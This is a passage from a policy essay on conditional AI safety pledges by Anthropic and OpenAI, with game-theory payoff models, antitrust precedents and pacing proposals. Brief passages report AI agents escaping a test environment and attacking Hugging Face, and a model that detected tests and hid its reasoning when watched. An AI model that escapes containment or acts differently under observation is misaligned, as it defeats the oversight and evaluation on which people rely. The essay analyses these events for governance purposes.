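| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
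| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their safety |
| A competitor has a better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic has not promised to delay when it has no clear lead and at least one competitor is careless, which is the case it gave as its reason for changing the policy. The second commitment works like a minimum participation clause that requires everyone to take part. If there are four such competitors and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it has only a 41% chance of getting strong evidence about all four. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026),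 which took effect in July, still included the appendix.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, sums up the rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which leaves out all four conditions.

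Anthropic's appendix resembles a conditional promise to delay, while OpenAI's clause resembles a conditional threat to lower its safeguards. When the evidence about rivals is poor, Anthropic has no duty to delay and OpenAI has no reason to lower its safeguards, so OpenAI's version is more cautious on paper. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and its *Preparedness Framework v2* lets leadership reject the recommendations of the company's safety advisers.

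These are closer to Schelling's warnings, because each company is telling its rivals what it expects will be in its own interest. Neither names a guarantee it wants from anyone, so these are not full exit threats.

### What a developer will do alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, but the second and third steps need rivals or governments to act.

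Sam Altman said that OpenAI would adopt the evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Altman, Musk and Anthropic's CEO therefore all backed the same call, but at least one of them meant something much narrower by it.

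On 29 September leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It asks each company to monitor its models, empower an internal team to verify this, submit to an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the accord uses "should" throughout, names no auditors, sets no deadlines and has no penalties, and that every signatory already does most of what it asks. Trump called it "morally binding". No company's duties under the accord depend on what the others do, so a signatory that complies has no guarantee that the rest will. The accord seems to fit Barrett's finding that agreements attract many members when they ask for little.

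Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law that would, among other things, limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that he wants every developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days in the meantime. It has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

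The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days roughly indicates how much of Anthropic's restraint is conditional, since it will accept the longer wait if the law imposes it on everybody. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would add about a year to a year and a half.

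### When is the threat believable?

Leaving an alliance mainly hurts its members, whereas a developer that drops its safeguards may cause a disaster that hurts everybody, including itself. This makes a threat to drop safeguards more damaging, but it can also make the threat harder to believe.

Suppose two developers each make 10 if both keep their safeguards or both drop them. If only one drops them, it takes some of the other's business and makes 14, while the other makes 6. Each developer that drops its safeguards adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. The table shows one developer's average payoff, depending on how it sees the danger.

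| How the developer sees a catastrophe | If its rival keeps safeguards | If its rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| It would lose 30 | 10 by keeping, 11 by dropping | 3 by keeping, 4 by dropping |
| It would lose 60 | 10 by keeping, 8 by dropping | 0 by keeping, −2 by dropping |
| It would lose 60, and its safety research helps only if it keeps up | 10 by keeping, 8 by dropping | 0 by keeping, 1 by dropping |

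The developer in the first row can credibly threaten to drop its safeguards if its rival does, because it would get 4 instead of 3. The threat is also self-harming, because if both drop their safeguards they get 4 each, when they could have had 10. But the developer's promise to keep its safeguards is weak, since it would rather drop them even if its rival kept its own.

In the second row, the developer takes the danger more seriously and would keep its safeguards whatever its rival did, so its threat to drop them is empty. A company whose leaders say in public that AI could be catastrophic therefore has some trouble persuading its rivals that it would drop its own safeguards if they were careless.

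Anthropic's reasoning in version 3.0 offers a way around this problem, which the third row illustrates with numbers. If a cautious developer falls behind, it can no longer do useful research on the most advanced models. Suppose this research would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 5 points once the rival had dropped its safeguards. Keeping up then adds only 5 points to the risk, and the developer does slightly better by dropping its safeguards too. It also prefers to keep them if its rival does. Both halves of its conditional policy are therefore believable without a penalty for breaking them, but the developer does need evidence about its rival.

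The developer also doesn't need very much evidence that a rival will keep its safeguards. If *q* is the chance that the rival does, the developer gets 10*q* on average by keeping its own safeguards and 1 + 7*q* by dropping them, so it should keep them whenever *q* is above one third. With four independent rivals, any one of which could do the same damage, each would have to be about 76% likely to keep its safeguards. This is still less than the "strong evidence" about all of them that Anthropic's appendix requires.

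The claim about research is the weak point, because a developer that wants to keep up with its rivals to make money has a strong incentive to say that its presence at the frontier makes the world safer, and outsiders can't easily measure whether it does.

### Would the rivals mind?

A rival also has to lose more if the developer stops holding back than it would by giving the guarantee. With the level of danger in the first row, a rival would get 10 if both were bound. If it stayed unbound, it would get 11 if the developer held back anyway and 4 if the developer stopped. It should therefore give the guarantee if it thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance, about 14%, that the developer will carry out its threat.

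But a rival that sees no danger would get 14 by staying unbound while the developer held back, and 10 if the developer stopped holding back. Being bound would also give it 10, so it never gains by agreeing to be bound. The threat therefore works only on rivals that already see some danger. A developer that wants a guarantee may do better by persuading its rivals of the danger than by threatening to increase it.

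Many people at the rival companies share the fear. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, as writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatories asked for a commitment device without making any threat. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they disagreed about what the device should be. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would prefer the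 companies to design it voluntarily before the government steps in.

### What formal models of AI races add

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), study races in which competitors can go faster by being less safe, but an accident would harm them all. Competitors who learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and can slow down, or that they are nearly level, in which case they take more risks to get ahead. In their model, a race in which everyone's capabilities are public is safer than one in which each competitor knows only its own, unless a small lead is nearly enough to decide the winner. Races are also safer when the loser keeps a larger share of the benefits.

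*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), by The Anh Han and colleagues, comes closest to the pledges that companies are making now. In their model, developers can commit to acting safely or make no commitment, and they copy strategies that succeed. Penalising every risky developer can do harm, because some risks are worth taking. Penalising only those who break a voluntary promise leads to good outcomes in all the short races they consider. This result depends on someone detecting and punishing broken promises, and the White House accord provides for no punishment.

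*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an older model in which openness can increase the danger. Teams choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the first to finish either succeeds or causes a disaster. Teams take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Extra teams and greater hostility between them can also make a disaster more likely.

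These results suggest that outside evaluators should report whether a company is keeping its safeguards and be more careful with news about who is ahead, though the two kinds of information are hard to separate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and has been assessing Anthropic since October, published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. The public has good reason to want to know this, but publishing it could make rivals hurry in a close race.

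### Were the 2026 pauses costly signals?

A pause is a sunk cost in Fearon's sense, because the developer can't get the lost time back. Sinking costs is a poor way to prove a willingness to leave, but a better way to prove concern about safety.

Suppose any developer that pauses loses 1. A careful developer values the extra safety at 1.5 and a careless one values it at 0.2. If a reputation for caution is worth 0.5, the careful developer gains 1 by pausing and the careless one would lose 0.3, so only the careful one pauses. If the reputation is worth more than 0.8, both pause, and pausing no longer shows which developer is careful.

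OpenAI's pause is weak evidence by this standard because it followed an incident. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at the company, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A careless developer might well have done the same after such an embarrassment. Rodriguez calls the pause expensive and admirable, but adds that OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether the model was safe.

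Amodei seems to have expected the same objection. He wrote that Anthropic's delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", and The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

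Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and the company decides when it is ready. It had listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before the announcement, so a reputation for caution may have been worth a lot. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason. The best evidence that the delay was real is that Anthropic's October prospectus had already mentioned it as a risk to investors, and a false statement in a prospectus could have led to legal trouble.

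A convincing pause makes a developer's promise to hold back more believable, but it makes the threat to stop holding back less so, because the developer has just held back without any guarantee from its rivals. Those rivals can then do nothing and still benefit. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic gave up less than this comparison suggests, since it released two models of its own on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

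### Could anybody check a guarantee?

Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*" and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison makes the present arrangement look better than it is, because bank supervisors work for a public authority that can punish the bank, whereas an AI company can choose its evaluators and decide what to show them.

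Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have done something useful by letting evaluators in, but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A rival would worry about this even more than an ordinary critic would, because an evaluator who works in several companies could carry secrets between them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions the evaluators' independence, citing links between one of METR's funders and Anthropic. It also says Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

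Even with full access, evaluators might not be able to determine whether a model is safe. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. If evaluators can't determine whether a model is safe, they can't certify that a rival has contained the risk of catastrophe, the condition on which Anthropic's second commitment depends.

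A guarantee about actions is easier to check than one about safety. An evaluator inside a company could see whether the company had started a large training run, or whether a new model was doing research before its waiting period ended. But checking actions still requires judgment. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety work, and the same experiment can easily be both safety work and work that makes models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety work.

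### The limits set by competition law

Even if rivals could check each other's commitments, American competition law might prevent them from making those commitments to each other. The law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are particularly suspicious of agreements between competitors to limit output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. If the court decided that the agreement's only purpose was to restrict production, a safety argument probably wouldn't save it.

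The main precedent is a 1978 Supreme Court case. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument without considering whether it was true. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked competition experts about AI safety agreements, and one cited this case as a reason to doubt that regulators could weigh safety against lost competition. Most of the experts opposed a special exemption for AI companies but thought official guidance would help.

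Holland & Knight contrast an agreement to "collectively slow capability development" with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it leaves out the guarantee that a developer afraid of falling behind would want most, that its rivals will slow down too.

Announcing a condition publicly doesn't fully remove the antitrust risk either. In 2004 Valassis, an American publisher of newspaper coupons, told investors that it would stop fighting for market share and raise its prices, but would return to a price war if its only competitor didn't go along. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled the case in 2006. Like a conditional safety pledge, its statement combined a promise with a threat. An AI developer could reply that it wants to prevent accidents, not raise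 prices, but after the engineers' case it couldn't be sure that this defense would succeed.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says officials are less concerned about companies sharing technical information. A 2014 policy statement reassures companies that exchange warnings about cyberattacks, but it doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

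A law that bound each developer separately would avoid this problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything. It would also cover those that refused to cooperate, which is Amodei's main reason for preferring it. The government would then have to provide the guarantee, and a developer's threat to its rivals would matter much less. So far neither of the two governments that matter most has been willing. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese side called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

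### Realistic protection or a ready excuse?

The best argument for conditional pledges is that an unconditional one did not last. Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate stood for more than two years, but the company withdrew it before it had to pause, a sacrifice it feared. A pledge that a company would abandon under pressure falsely reassures its rivals and the public. A conditional pledge requires less of the company, so it may last longer. It also gives rivals a reason to be careful, because their carelessness would release the others from their pledges.

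Critics reply that this gives a company an excuse in advance. One participant in the discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong argued that the old policy clearly read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have said so if it had meant to bind itself only when others did. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. Tech Trenches says an earlier Anthropic pledge, which applied only if every rival did the same, "never has to be kept" because at least one rival will never do the same.

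That last criticism applies to some conditions more than others. A pledge that depends on every developer in the world is nearly always void, but one that depends on the two or three closest rivals might not be. The criticism is also weaker against OpenAI's clause, because its safeguards stay in place until somebody else acts. A company can also try to bring about its own condition. Anthropic has let in evaluators and asked for a law that would bind it for 60 to 90 days at a time, which would be odd if it only wanted an excuse. But asking for a law that seems unlikely to pass is also an easy way to look responsible.

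As a more direct test, Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. In his November essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. A guarantee from China would address only the first. If the other two are enough for him, Anthropic would not stop whatever its rivals promised, and would at most slow down in return for their guarantees.
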